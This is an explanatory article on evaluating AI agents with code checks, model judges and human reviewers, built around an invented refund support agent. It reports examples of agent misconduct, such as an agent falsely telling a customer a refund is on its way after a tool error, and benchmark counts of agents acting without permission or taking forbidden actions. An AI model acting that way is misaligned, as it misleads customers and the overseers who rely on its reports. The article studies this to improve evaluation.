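# Evaluating AI agents with automated scoring and selective human review

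## What is scored, who scores it, and how the loop runs

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools and changing things outside the conversation. A customer-support agent, for instance, looks up an order, reads the refund policy, issues the refund and writes to the customer. Evaluating an agent means judging whether each piece of its work was good enough, then using those judgments to estimate how good the agent is overall. Few companies have the staff to read everything their agents do, so software scores most of the work and people score a small part.

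Agents are harder to test than earlier language models, for which developers mostly graded one reply to one prompt. An agent's early mistake can spoil later steps, and the result that matters may be in a database instead of the reply.

### Runs, traces and outcomes

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task or one conversation. The trace is the full record of that run, including messages, tool calls and tool results. The outcome is the state of the world after the run. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference between trace and outcome with a flight booking. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

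Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a broken kettle, and the refund tool returns an error. If the agent carries on as if the tool had worked and ends with "Your refund is on its way," the run has failed, because the payments database holds no refund. Someone who reads only the messages would miss the failure, since the agent is polite and the problem appears solved.

An agent can also reach the right outcome through a faulty process. For example, it might refund the correct amount without checking who the customer was. A check of the outcome alone would pass this run. The fault appears only in the trace, so a team needs to check both.

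Anthropic points out that an evaluation covers the model together with the software around it, which supplies the instructions and tools and carries out the tool calls. A team that rewrites the instructions or swaps a tool therefore has a new version to test, even if the model stays the same. A single run is weak evidence, because the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. If an agent succeeds in 75% of its runs at a task, and the runs are independent, it will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

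### Code checks, judges and reviewers

A code check is ordinary software that passes or fails a run by a fixed rule. In the kettle case, it could query the payments database for a refund of the right amount or search the trace for a call to the identity-check tool. It costs almost nothing per run, and an engineer can quickly see why a run failed.

A code check misses whatever its author did not foresee. Anthropic gives an example from CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the computed results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, first scored 42%, partly because a check that expected 96.124991… rejected 96.12. The model scored 95% after repairs to the grading and the tasks, and with less restrictive software around it. In another test, the same model found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the passenger better than the expected solution,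 but the check marked it as a failure. Fixed rules can also be too lenient. A check that looks only for a refund will pass an agent that refunds a customer who had no right to one.

Teams use a judge for questions that no fixed rule can settle, such as whether the agent explained the decision clearly or whether its answer followed from the policy it had looked up. The judge is a language model that scores a run against written criteria, called a rubric. Each verdict requires a model call, so it costs more than a code check but usually far less than a person's time. The verdict can change when the judge reads the same trace again. A judge that receives the messages without the database record also can't tell that the refund never happened. Anthropic advises teams to let the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information, and to compare its verdicts closely with those of human experts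 before they trust it.

A judge flags the runs it scores as failures. A false flag may waste a few minutes of a reviewer's time. A failure that the judge passes is harder to deal with, because nobody has a reason to open that run again.

The reviewer is a person who reads a trace and gives a verdict on it, and the recorded verdict is a label. Reviewers are slow and expensive, and on specialised work they have to be experts. But they notice problems that no existing criterion covers, and many good criteria start from what they notice. They also get tired and disagree with one another, so a label is strong evidence about a run but can be wrong. A reviewer who sees only the conversation will miss the absent refund, just as the judge did. Showing the database record next to the trace fixes this.

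One task can have several graders. Anthropic's guide describes a support task in which code checks that the ticket was resolved, the refund was processed, the agent verified the customer's identity, the amount was no more than 100, and the conversation took no more than ten turns. An LLM judge then decides whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution, and followed the policy it had retrieved. No person grades the individual runs in this example. The guide recommends using code where possible, a judge where code is not enough, and people sparingly to check the other graders.

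### Offline and online evaluation

Offline evaluation scores an agent's runs on a fixed set of tasks before release. The team can repeat it after every change without harming customers, and whoever wrote each task knows what should have happened. However, the tasks may not resemble what customers ask, in which case a high score creates false confidence.

Online evaluation means scoring real runs after release. By the time a grader sees a failure, it has already affected a customer, and nobody wrote down the right answer beforehand. Some code checks still work, such as comparing a promised refund with the payments database. But software can't as easily tell whether the customer's story justified the refund, so a judge or a reviewer decides that.

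Online scoring is less common than offline scoring. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* survey collected 1,340 responses in November and December 2025. Of the respondents' organisations, 52.4% ran offline evaluations and 37.3% ran online ones. Among those with agents in production, the online share was 44.8%. Nearly a quarter of the organisations that ran any evaluations did both. LangChain sells evaluation tools, and its public survey probably over-represents people who already care about evaluation, so the true shares may well be lower.

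### How many teams combine a judge with people

The closest study of deployed agents is *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), for which Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. Of those responses, 86 concerned deployed systems, including pilots. Of these systems, 74% used human checking, 52% used a judge and 42% used rule-based checks, while 39% used both a judge and human checking.

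Only 31 respondents answered that question, however, so the percentages correspond to 23, 16, 13 and 12 systems. Of the 16 systems with a judge, 12 also had people checking, which is the more useful figure here. Even if the 31 had been a random sample, the 95% interval around the 74% would run from roughly 57% to 86%.

The participants were not a random sample. They were recruited through professional networks, agent-focused events and an online course, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. Pan and colleagues rightly offer the findings as qualitative evidence about practice "rather than as fixed prevalence estimates".

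The abstract also makes a stronger claim than the survey supports. In the abstract, 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but in the results section 74% only "rely on" human checking. A team can rely on its reviewers and still rely more on its code checks. Respondents could tick any or all of the methods built into their system that gave them confidence in its output, but they were not asked in this question which method was the main one. The human category covered expert review, manual citation checks, crowdsourced ratings and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weak spots), so a team that ticked only red teaming would count towards the 74%.

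In this study, human checking also includes people approving an agent's proposal before anyone acts on it, such as engineers deciding whether to carry out a recommended repair. This protects the user, but it provides a measure of quality only if someone records and counts the verdicts.

Every interviewed team that used a judge paired it with human review. In two cases, an insurance-claims workflow and an assistant for cloud engineers and business staff, the judge gave each response a confidence score. The teams sent low-confidence responses to experts and checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random checks are easy to drop when reviewers are busy, but without them a team would have no way to learn which high-confidence judgments are wrong.

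*The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) is a newer survey with far more respondents and looser categories. Barr Yaron, a partner at the venture investor Amplify Partners, ran it with the software companies Notion and Vercel. It had 1,048 respondents, about 68% of them at organisations with fewer than 100 people. To evaluate AI outputs, 61% used manual review or "vibe checks" (informal impressions of whether the output seems good), 41% used a judge, 36% used unit or integration tests and 27% used fixed test sets. Another 11% had no formal process. The lower figure for judges does not show that their use fell after 2025, because different people answered a different question, this time about AI outputs in general.

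Notion's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI*, the organisers' own account of the survey, reports 1,053 responses collected between May 16 and June 15, 2026. Among respondents who used agents, the share whose agents could write data rose from 52% in 2025 to 90%, and 25% let agents write without human approval. Nobody sees those agents' changes as they happen, so if an agent damages a record, somebody has to find the damage afterwards.

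None of these surveys measures how good the checking was. A team that compares its judge with expert labels every month would give the same answer as a team that wrote a judge prompt once and never reviewed it.

### An invented support agent, and the loop around it

Suppose a company runs a support agent that handles 10,000 conversations a week. The example is invented, but customer service was the most common main use of agents in LangChain's survey, at 26.5%. The 10,000 exclude large refunds because a person checks every one of those.

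Each week, the company's reviewers can read 300 of the 10,000 conversations, or 3%. The team does not know it, but 700 of the 10,000 (7%) fail, meaning that a careful reader with the trace and the database record would mark them as failed.

The best way to use 300 reviews depends on whether the goal is to find failures or to measure how often they occur. Reading 300 conversations at random lets the reviewers estimate the failure rate, but they should expect to find only about 21 of the 700 failures. Reading only conversations that the judge flagged would probably turn up many more, but the reviewers would learn nothing about the conversations it passed. Even if the judge flagged all 700 failures and nothing else, 400 of them would go unread.

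The work runs in a loop:

1. The team reads traces and notes in plain words what went wrong. Before launch these come from trial conversations, afterwards from real ones. For a first test set, Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a good start, since early changes to an agent tend to have effects large enough to see in a small set.

2. It turns the notes into criteria and gives each criterion to code, to the judge or to a reviewer. A criterion is ready when two experts, working apart, would reach the same verdict with it.

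3. It tests the judge. Reviewers label a set of runs, and the team counts how many failed runs the judge lets through and how many good runs it flags.

4. Code checks and the judge score everything: every run on the test tasks before a release, and all 10,000 conversations each week after it.

5. The team sends chosen cases to people. Part of the 300 reviews goes to flagged or doubtful conversations. Another part goes to an audit sample, which is a random draw from the conversations that the judge passed.

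6. With the machine scores and the labels together, the team decides whether the new version may replace the old one.

7. It monitors the live agent, because customers start asking about new things and the company changes its policies. Anthropic recommends reading a sample of traces every week even when the numbers look calm.

8. It turns the failures it has found into new test tasks. Tasks that the agent comes to handle dependably move into the regression suite, which the team reruns at each change.

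A team can carry out most of these steps and still not improve its agent. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025 about how they evaluate products built on language models. Some had collected evaluation data but could not use it to make improvements, because they could not tell whether a failure came from the instructions, document retrieval or the model itself. Nineteen interviews cannot establish how common this problem is. The invented company's engineers would face it if their weekly report showed only that 7% of conversations failed, because they would not know what to fix.

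Engineers can use the traces to find out why the agent failed. If the refund tool returned an error and the agent ignored it, the engineers can change how the agent handles errors. If the agent looked up last year's refund policy, the problem is in the document search. If it found the right policy but misread it, the engineers can try clearer instructions first, then a different model.

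## Finding how the agent fails and assigning each check to code, a model or a person

The loop begins with reading traces to learn what the agent gets wrong, which *AI Evals*, a guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, calls error analysis. Someone who understands the customers should read the traces and take notes, then group similar notes into failure types and count them. The team can then write pass or fail criteria for only the types worth checking.

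### Reading traces

The reader follows a run from the customer's first message to its end and notes the first thing that went wrong. For example, a support agent might open the wrong order, then quote the wrong price, refund the wrong amount and confirm the return of the wrong item. A team that counts these as four separate errors may spend a week on refund amounts when the fault is in the order search. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the same rule for agents that write software, where a plan aimed at the wrong module spoils all the work that follows. The reader can tell a cause from a symptom by asking whether the later errors would still have happened if the earlier step had been right. If the agent was also rude to the customer, the reader notes that as a separate failure.

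The note describes what went wrong ("said the refund was on its way, but the tool had returned an error") and leaves the reason for later. It should also cover problems that aren't the model's fault, such as when the agent reports that an order has shipped but can't give the customer the tracking link because it has no tool for fetching it.

*AI Evals* recommends a pool of about 100 varied traces for review. A person should annotate at least 30 of them before a model makes any suggestions, because early suggestions can steer the reader towards what the model flags. An agent can then search the rest of the pool for similar failures while the person accepts or rejects each one. The reading stops when new traces no longer add a failure type or change an existing one.

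These numbers come from experience, and samples of this size can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs in 1% of conversations has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 random traces, and a 74% chance of not appearing in 30. At the invented company, where 7% of conversations fail, 100 random traces would contain about seven failures, which is too few to sort into types. The team should look mainly at traces where trouble is likely, such as those with complaints, repeated tool calls or unusually long conversations, and add some random traces to catch surprises. Counts from this pool help the team decide what to look at first, but they don't show how often each failure happens to customers, because the team favored traces likely to contain failures.

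A team with no customers yet has to invent conversations. *AI Evals* suggests listing the ways requests differ, such as the type of issue, the customer's mood and whether it is a first contact. Someone writes 20 combinations by hand, then a model produces more and turns the combinations into messages. A model asked only for "test queries" tends to repeat the same few.

The next step is to group the failures into themes, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests roughly five to ten. A model can propose the themes, but a person has to check the result. *AI Evals* gives the example of a model that files both "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" under login issues, though they need different fixes.

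Suppose the support team reads 100 trial conversations and finds a failure in 32. In 11 the agent claimed an action that had not happened, in 9 it misquoted the policy, in 6 it skipped the identity check, in 4 it could not supply a tracking link, and 2 fit none of these groups. The tracking link failures need no check because the fix is to give the agent a new tool. If the agent's instructions never mentioned the identity check, the team should add it to them before building anything elaborate. For the largest group, the team writes a criterion: "Fail if the agent tells the customer that an action is complete and neither the tool result nor the database shows it."

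*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* acknowledges that it has no controlled result showing that this procedure improves an agent. It still recommends the procedure because it leaves a record others can use to check how the team got from its own traces to its measurements.

### Pass or fail, and partial credit

*AI Evals* recommends judging every criterion as pass or fail instead of scoring it from 1 to 5. Two reviewers may agree that a reply was poor but disagree on whether it deserves a 2 or a 3, and undecided reviewers tend to choose the middle of the scale. Having only two options forces them to decide, which is quicker and exposes unclear criteria sooner. The guide also claims that scales need larger samples to detect a difference. This is doubtful as a general rule, because a reliable five-point score carries more information than a pass or fail, but five-point scores are seldom that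 reliable, which is a better argument against using them.

A single pass or fail verdict per run hides partial progress. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately, but a team that sees only "fail" both times can't tell that it is making progress. The team can keep pass or fail verdicts and still give partial credit if it splits the task into several checks and reports how many each run passed.

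Combining the checks into one score can hide a serious failure. A run that passes five of six checks scores 83%, even if the failed check was whether the money went to the right person. The team should decide in advance which checks fail a run outright. *AI Evals* suggests reporting a pass-all rate, meaning the share of runs that pass every check, with a separate rate for the checks that should block a release. The pass-all rate tends to fall when a team adds checks, so a lower rate may not mean the agent got worse. For example, if six independent checks each pass 98% of runs, only 89% of runs pass all six.

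### Criteria change while people grade

Graders often discover what they want only when they see output that falls short of it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) called this criteria drift. They asked nine practitioners to build automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known entities, such as people and companies, from tweets. Each had 100 outputs and up to 40 minutes. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two of them began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities were proper nouns.

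The participants needed criteria to grade, but they had to grade some examples to work out what their criteria were. One participant who started with the criteria regretted it and told the researchers, "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first."

The study is small and its task is much simpler than an agent's. Shankar also co-wrote *AI Evals*, so the guide's advice on this point is not independent support. But *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after seeing outputs. It also raised the question of whether graders are learning what matters or merely adapting to the outputs in front of them. In the proper-noun case, the strict rule may never have been sensible, or two people may have relaxed it because the model kept failing it. A team can guard against merely adapting to outputs by writing down a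 customer-based reason for each change, then trying the new wording on traces that nobody used to write it.

Labels that reviewers gave under the old wording of a rule may be wrong under the new wording. Suppose a reviewer labels 40 traces under the rule that the agent must state the deadline for returning an item, then decides that the deadline matters only if the customer still has the item. Some of the fails should now be passes. If nobody corrects them, the team will later blame the judge for disagreeing with labels that the reviewer no longer believes are right.

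When a criterion changes, *AI Evals* advises relabelling the affected examples. If every label records the criterion's version and a short reason, the team can search for these examples instead of rereading everything. Reviewers should also feel free to contradict their earlier verdicts. One of Shankar's participants twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, just to stay consistent with previous grades.

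### Who should apply each criterion

Once a criterion has settled, the team decides whether code, a judge or a reviewer will apply it. A judge takes real work to set up: *AI Evals* estimates more than 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance. It therefore makes sense to look for a cheaper option first, with these questions in order:

1. Can software check the outcome? If a payment record or a database entry settles the matter, write a code check.

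2. Can the grader read the verdict off the trace, or must it work the verdict out? A call to the identity tool is visible in the trace, and code can find it. An apology is visible too, but customers get it in many wordings, so a judge should look for it. Whether a customer deserves a refund is harder, because the grader has to combine the story, the order date and the policy. That is the same work the agent did, and a judge can make the same mistake. Give the judge the relevant facts or a worked answer, or else use a reviewer.

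3. Would two experts agree on the verdict? If not, rewrite the criterion before automating it. If they still disagree, choose one expert whose verdict counts and leave the check with that person.

4. What does a missed failure cost, and can anyone undo it? If the damage is small and reversible, a check after the run is enough. If it is serious or permanent, the check should run before the action takes effect, and a person should decide the doubtful cases.

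A code check can still apply the wrong rule. The participants in Shankar and colleagues' study all wanted to keep hashtags out of the results, but they meant different things by it. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" entirely, while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same code, which looked for the hashtag character and so suited only the second person. More grading did not help, because every version of the code that the tool offered had the same flaw. *AI Evals* recommends testing each condition in a code check on examples that should pass and examples that should fail, which would have exposed the problem.

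Letting several judges stand in for the two experts is also a mistake. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model clarified rubrics without using any human labels. The judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people. The researchers also planned to move suitable criteria into code, but the model found none among 75 taken from existing rubrics, including one for conversations about health. Code can check more of a support agent's work, since much of it leaves a record in a database.

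### Six checks on the refund agent

| Check | Who decides | What the grader needs | When a person reads the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity verified | Code | Tool calls and their results, in order | When the code check itself looks wrong |
| Amount within limit | Code | All refunds on the order, the price paid, the limit | When the code check itself looks wrong |
| Policy quoted correctly | Judge | The agent's messages and the policy in force that day | When the judge answers "Unknown", and for some of its flags |
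| Tone | Judge | The messages | In a small sample |
| Refund to the wrong person | Code, before payment | The payer, the recipient and recent account changes | At every mismatch or suspicious change |
| Customer in distress | Judge, during the conversation | The messages so far | At every flag, immediately |

The identity check must confirm that the agent successfully called the identity tool before the refund and that the tool returned a match. Otherwise, it will pass an agent that got "no match" and paid anyway. The amount check should add up all refunds on an order. With a limit of 100, a check on single payments would allow two refunds of 60.

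*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) distinguishes what an agent did from what it said about policy. An agent may be right to refuse a refund and still cite a 14-day limit that doesn't exist. A check on its actions would pass that run, so the team needs a separate check on its statements. The judge should see the policy that applied on the day of the conversation. Otherwise, once the company changes its rules, the judge will fail quotations that were correct at the time.

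Tone matters less, since a curt reply rarely does lasting damage. Cao and colleagues used a judge to score three models in simulated airline and retail support, and all three received perfect marks for tone. Either none of them was rude or the judge was too lenient. If the invented company gets the same result and its reviewers confirm it, the team can score tone in a sample of conversations, since scoring all 10,000 a week is hardly worth the money. Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each quality in the rubric, so the team can drop the tone check or run it on fewer conversations without changing the policy check.

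Code can easily check whether a refund's recipient matches the original payer, but a refund to the wrong person is hard to reverse, so the refund tool should compare the two before sending any money. Engineers call a check that can stop an action a guardrail. This one doesn't catch a thief who has taken over a customer's account, because the payer and recipient still match in the records. A recent change of email address or bank details is a good reason to hold the refund and ask a person.

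Distress is the hardest of the six. No database field records it, experts will disagree about mild cases, and a missed case may cause harm that a refund can't repair. The judge should flag even weak signs, and a person should take over while the customer is still there. *AI Evals* warns that judges are usually too slow to check replies before the customer sees them, but this one can run alongside the conversation without delaying any reply. False flags take up reviewers' time, and reading 40 flagged conversations a week would use 13% of the company's 300 reviews. The criterion should therefore describe danger or serious hardship, not annoyance about a late parcel.

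### The first test tasks

The failures from the traces also supply the first offline tasks. In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic recommends 20 to 50 tasks, starting with what developers already test by hand. Once the agent is live, teams can draw tasks from the bug tracker and the support queue, beginning with the problems that hurt users most.

Each task should have a reference solution, a known correct result that passes every grader. For the broken kettle, this would be a completed identity check, then a refund of the full price to the card used to buy it. If the reference solution fails, the fault is in the task or the grader, not the agent.

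The set also needs cases where the agent should hold back. When Anthropic tested web search in Claude, it included questions that called for a search, such as the weather, and questions the model could answer without one, such as who founded Apple. Without the second kind, a model that searched for everything would have scored perfectly. Similarly, an agent that refunds everyone will pass a refund test that includes only deserving customers. The team should add customers who ask too late, ask about someone else's order, or want only information.

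Every run should start from a clean copy of the database. If a refund from the previous run is still there, a check for a refund will pass an agent that did nothing.

Practitioners disagree about whether to write tests before the agent can do the job. Anthropic favours it, partly because two engineers can read the same specification and interpret unusual cases differently, and writing a test makes them resolve the difference. *AI Evals* generally advises against it, because nobody can foresee how a language model will fail and teams waste effort on failures they imagined. It allows an exception for fixed constraints, such as a ban on mentioning competitors.

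For the refund agent, the two positions differ less than they seem to. The team can write tests for the identity rule and the refund limit on the first day because both are company policy, but nobody could have predicted that the agent would quote last year's policy.

### When the path matters

Anthropic advises teams to grade what the agent produced, not the path it took. Tests that require an exact sequence of tool calls, which developers are often tempted to write, fail agents that take a valid but unexpected route. *AgentLens* (2026) offers some support for this advice. Of 1,136 coding runs that passed their tests, it classes 122 (10.7%) as lucky passes, in which a weak process happened to produce correct code. It also identifies runs that took an unusual but sound route. A check that only compared each run with the common routes would have marked down these sound runs as well as the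 lucky passes.

Yet an agent can also break a rule while reaching a correct result, as in the refund paid without an identity check, and three studies have counted how often this happens. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tests agents on patient advocacy, which involves arranging care by dealing with insurers, clinics and suppliers. It uses 47 simulated cases built from real ones. As the agent takes each action, software checks whether it had the necessary permission, whether it had confirmed the facts it relied on, and whether the action was forbidden.

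Fourteen models produced 1,974 runs, of which 921 reached every required outcome. But 254 of those (28%) broke at least one rule. In 164 of them the agent lacked a permission it needed, and in 88 it did something forbidden. Counting the rules also changed the ranking of the models. Claude Opus 5 reached all outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%, but each reached all outcomes without breaking a rule in 52.5%.

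Studies of simulated customer service report higher rates, but their figures are less certain. Cao and colleagues found that 27% to 78% of the reported successes on τ-bench, a test with airline and retail requests, were "corrupt". GPT-5 judged the runs, so any mistakes it made affect those figures. The researchers also counted runs as corrupt when the agent left a customer's question unanswered, which is poor service but not a forbidden action.

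*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs (83%) that had perfect scores on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Those runs came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model, and some of the violations did not affect the final result. The 28% from *BABA-Bench* is more reliable because fixed rules decided each case, although a language model first translated the agents' requests into actions the software could check. The 28% may be too low, since the grading left out 134 rules of conduct that needed human-like judgment.

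A team can include these checks without prescribing every step. An agent in *BABA-Bench* can plan the case as it likes, provided it has the patient's consent before it sends out records. Similarly, the identity check only requires the agent to verify the customer before it pays. Anthropic's refund example requires a call to the identity tool, so its advice evidently allows such checks. A sensible default is to grade the outcome and add a path check wherever the company would object to the action even if the customer was satisfied.

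### How Descript moved from people to judges

The agent in Descript's video-editing software edits users' videos. No database can show whether an edit is good, so the company could not begin with code as the refund team does. Anthropic reports that Descript built its tests around three demands: don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well. At first, people graded the results by hand. Later, the product team defined the criteria, model judges applied them, and people periodically calibrated the judges. Descript now regularly runs one set of tests to measure quality and another to catch regressions.

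The 2026 talk *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) described how the company replays real user projects through the agent. When the model changes, the company can measure quality, cost, speed and errors in less than six hours. It has since begun to use signs of user dissatisfaction to guide development.

Other teams with subjective work can follow the same order. People did the grading at Descript while the company was still working out what made an edit good, and model judges took over once the product team could write down the criteria. Anthropic doesn't report how often the judges agree with human graders, so the case is evidence that such a system can run in practice, but not that its grades are correct.

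### What agents can do themselves

Agents can now help with much of this, including the search for failure types. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) presents AutoTraceGT, a system that derives failure types from traces on its own. Its developers compared its results with those of experts who had read roughly 500 runs on each of three benchmarks. It found at least 70% of the experts' failure types on every benchmark and 90.9% on the best one, along with some that the experts had not listed.

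*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) reports that when software derived a list of failure types from a system's own traces, the list matched experts' failure labels better than the benchmark's human-written list did. These tools look useful for widening a search, but they are a poor replacement for the first reading because the failure types they miss could include serious ones.

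Writing a complete evaluation is harder. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested this at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*. They gave coding assistants the source code and traces of 20 agents and asked for working evaluation software for each agent, once with general instructions and once with specific ones. An attempt succeeded if the software ran the first time and produced meaningful results from real data. An ordinary assistant that planned and then wrote the evaluation succeeded in 30% of 40 attempts. EvalAgent, which adds written guidance on evaluation, code templates and up-to-date software documentation, succeeded in 65%. Three experts compared the two without knowing which was which and preferred EvalAgent in 79.5% of their judgments.

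The ordinary assistants often planned a sensible criterion and then wrote a much cruder one, which a team that looked only at the plan would not have noticed. For a trip-planning agent, one assistant wrote code that searched the itinerary for 30 action words, so "the museum was closed" scored as well as a detailed plan for a visit. Depending on the method, such keyword matching appeared in 35% to 75% of the evaluations that assistants wrote without EvalAgent's guidance, and in 20% of EvalAgent's.

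Roughly a third of EvalAgent's evaluations needed manual repair, though many of the repairs were small. With the stronger of the two models tested, one software setting caused 9 of the 14 failures, and Zhou and colleagues estimate that correcting it would raise the success rate to 87.5%. All the experiments used Claude models from the 4.5 generation, and newer models may well do better. More seriously, the 65% success rate counts evaluations that ran and returned something meaningful. Nobody compared their verdicts on individual runs with an expert's, so an evaluation could count as a success and still pass runs that should fail.

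*AI Evals* divides the work sensibly between models and people. Models may group notes, search for similar failures and suggest better instructions for the agent. People should do the first reading, approve the failure types, work out the causes, and check by hand every label that the team will use to test a judge.

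## Testing the judge against human labels

Once a judge has a clear criterion, the team compares its verdicts with human labels. Researchers often skip this step. According to *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), researchers who study phone-operating agents choose a benchmark, adopt its judge and report the numbers without questioning them.

### Labelling and splitting the traces

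Reviewers should label the traces before they see the judge's verdicts, which can sway them. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, three experts labelled the same 100 traces without seeing the judge's verdicts. They had the same information as the judge, including its instructions and a list of changes to the database.

This makes the comparison fair to the judge, but reviewers and the judge can both miss a failure if neither has the payments record, as in the kettle case. Reviewers should therefore have that record even if the judge doesn't. Their disagreements with the judge will then show what information it needs.

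Two reviewers should label at least some of the traces separately. If they often disagree with each other, a low score for the judge may not mean that the judge is inaccurate. *Skill Coverage* (2026), which measures how thoroughly tests exercise an agent's written skills, first compared two people's labels to find out whether the rubric gave repeatable verdicts, then compared the judge's labels with the human ones. It froze the judge's prompt, the format of its evidence and the rule for turning its answers into labels only after both comparisons.

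*AI Evals* recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples for each type of failure. The team sets aside 10% to 20% of them for possible use in the judge's prompt, uses 40% to 45% to refine the prompt, and holds back the remaining 40% to 45% for one final test. The last two sets should each contain 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures where possible. All runs of the same task should go in the same set, so that the final test doesn't include examples very similar to ones the prompt's writer has already seen.

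Since 7% of the invented company's conversations fail, its reviewers would have to read about 570 random ones to find 40 failures. They can find failures faster by starting with complaints, reopened tickets and failed code checks, though these over-represent failures that somebody noticed. They should not search among the judge's own flags, because that would fill the set with failures the judge already catches and make the judge look better than it is.

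The team can also test the judge on planted failures. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tests judges on traces whose labels are correct by construction, so any flag on a clean trace is a false positive. An engineer could recreate the kettle failure by taking a good trace and replacing only the refund tool's reply with an error. Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the team should report the judge's results on the two separately.

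Labelling took 24 to 36 minutes per conversation in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026). At 30 minutes each, 200 traces would take 100 hours. The annotators compared voice and text versions and traced every speech-recognition error, so a single pass or fail verdict on a refund should take much less time.

### Reading the disagreements

The team runs the judge on the refining set and reads every trace where the judge and the reviewer disagree. Suppose the agent wrongly told a customer that the return period was 14 days, and the reviewer failed the run but the judge passed it. If the judge never received the return policy, the engineers should supply it. If the judge had the policy and overlooked the error, an example in the prompt may help. If the criterion doesn't say whether a wrong deadline matters when the customer gets the refund anyway, the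 team has to decide and relabel the affected traces.

When the judge and a human reviewer disagree, sometimes the reviewer was wrong and the label should change. But if reviewers recheck only the disagreements, every correction raises the judge's score, and reviewers won't find the mistakes that they and the judge both made. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well reduces this problem.

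After each revision, the team runs the judge on the refining set again. The score will improve partly by luck. If ten prompts all caught failures at a true rate of 80%, and their mistakes were unrelated, the best of them would score about 89% on average on a set with 40 failures. The kept-back set should therefore stay unused until the prompt is final. If the judge does badly on it and the team revises the prompt in response, those traces become part of the refining set, and the next final test needs new ones.

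### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

Suppose the support team keeps back 200 labelled traces, on which the judge gives these verdicts:

| Reviewer's label | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Good | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 48 | 152 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of failed runs that the judge flags, here 32 of 40, or 80%. Specificity is the share of good runs that it passes, here 144 of 160, or 90%. Overall, the judge agrees with the reviewers on 176 of the 200 traces, or 88%. This is only 8 percentage points higher than the agreement of a judge that passed every run and caught no failures.

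Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge and the reviewers would agree if each failed its usual share of traces at random. The reviewers failed 20% of the traces and the judge failed 24%. At random, both would fail 4.8% of traces (0.20 × 0.24) and both would pass 60.8% (0.80 × 0.76), so chance agreement is 65.6%. Observed agreement is 88%, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or about 0.65. For the judge that passes everything, observed and chance agreement are both 80%, so kappa is 0.

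*AgentLTL* (2026) compares a rule-based check with a judge on 1,917 traces. Both decided whether the agent's tool results supported its answer. They agreed on 77.6% of the traces, but kappa was only 0.09. The rule accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%, so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance.

The paper attributes the low kappa to this imbalance and concludes that the judge requires everything the rule does and more. Its percentages don't fit that conclusion, because they imply that the rule and the judge accepted only about 2.5% of the answers in common, and that the rule rejected about 60% of the answers the judge accepted. The comparison used no human labels, so it can't show which of the two was wrong.

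Correlation can also mislead. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) give the example of a judge that always scores 0.3 points lower than people do. Its correlation with their scores could be 0.95 while its kappa was 0.45. Of the 54 models the researchers tested on grading single answers, 36 passed their correlation threshold, and 27 of those also passed a test based on kappa.

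On a widely used scale, any kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement. The support team's judge would fall in that range despite missing one failure in five. Comparing the judge with a second reviewer on the same traces is more useful. In Han and colleagues' data, the average kappa between two people was 0.80.

Kappa also depends on the share of traces that failed. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the judge would have a kappa of 0.46 on live traffic where 7% of conversations fail, even though plain agreement would rise slightly to 89%. Sensitivity and specificity are more likely than kappa to stay the same on live traffic, provided the live conversations resemble the labelled ones.

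If they do hold, the judge will catch 560 of the 700 failures in a week and miss 140. It will also flag 930 good conversations, so only 38% of its flags will be correct, compared with 67% in the test. In total, it will flag 14.9% of conversations, although only 7% failed. The team therefore has to correct for the judge's errors before it reports a failure rate.

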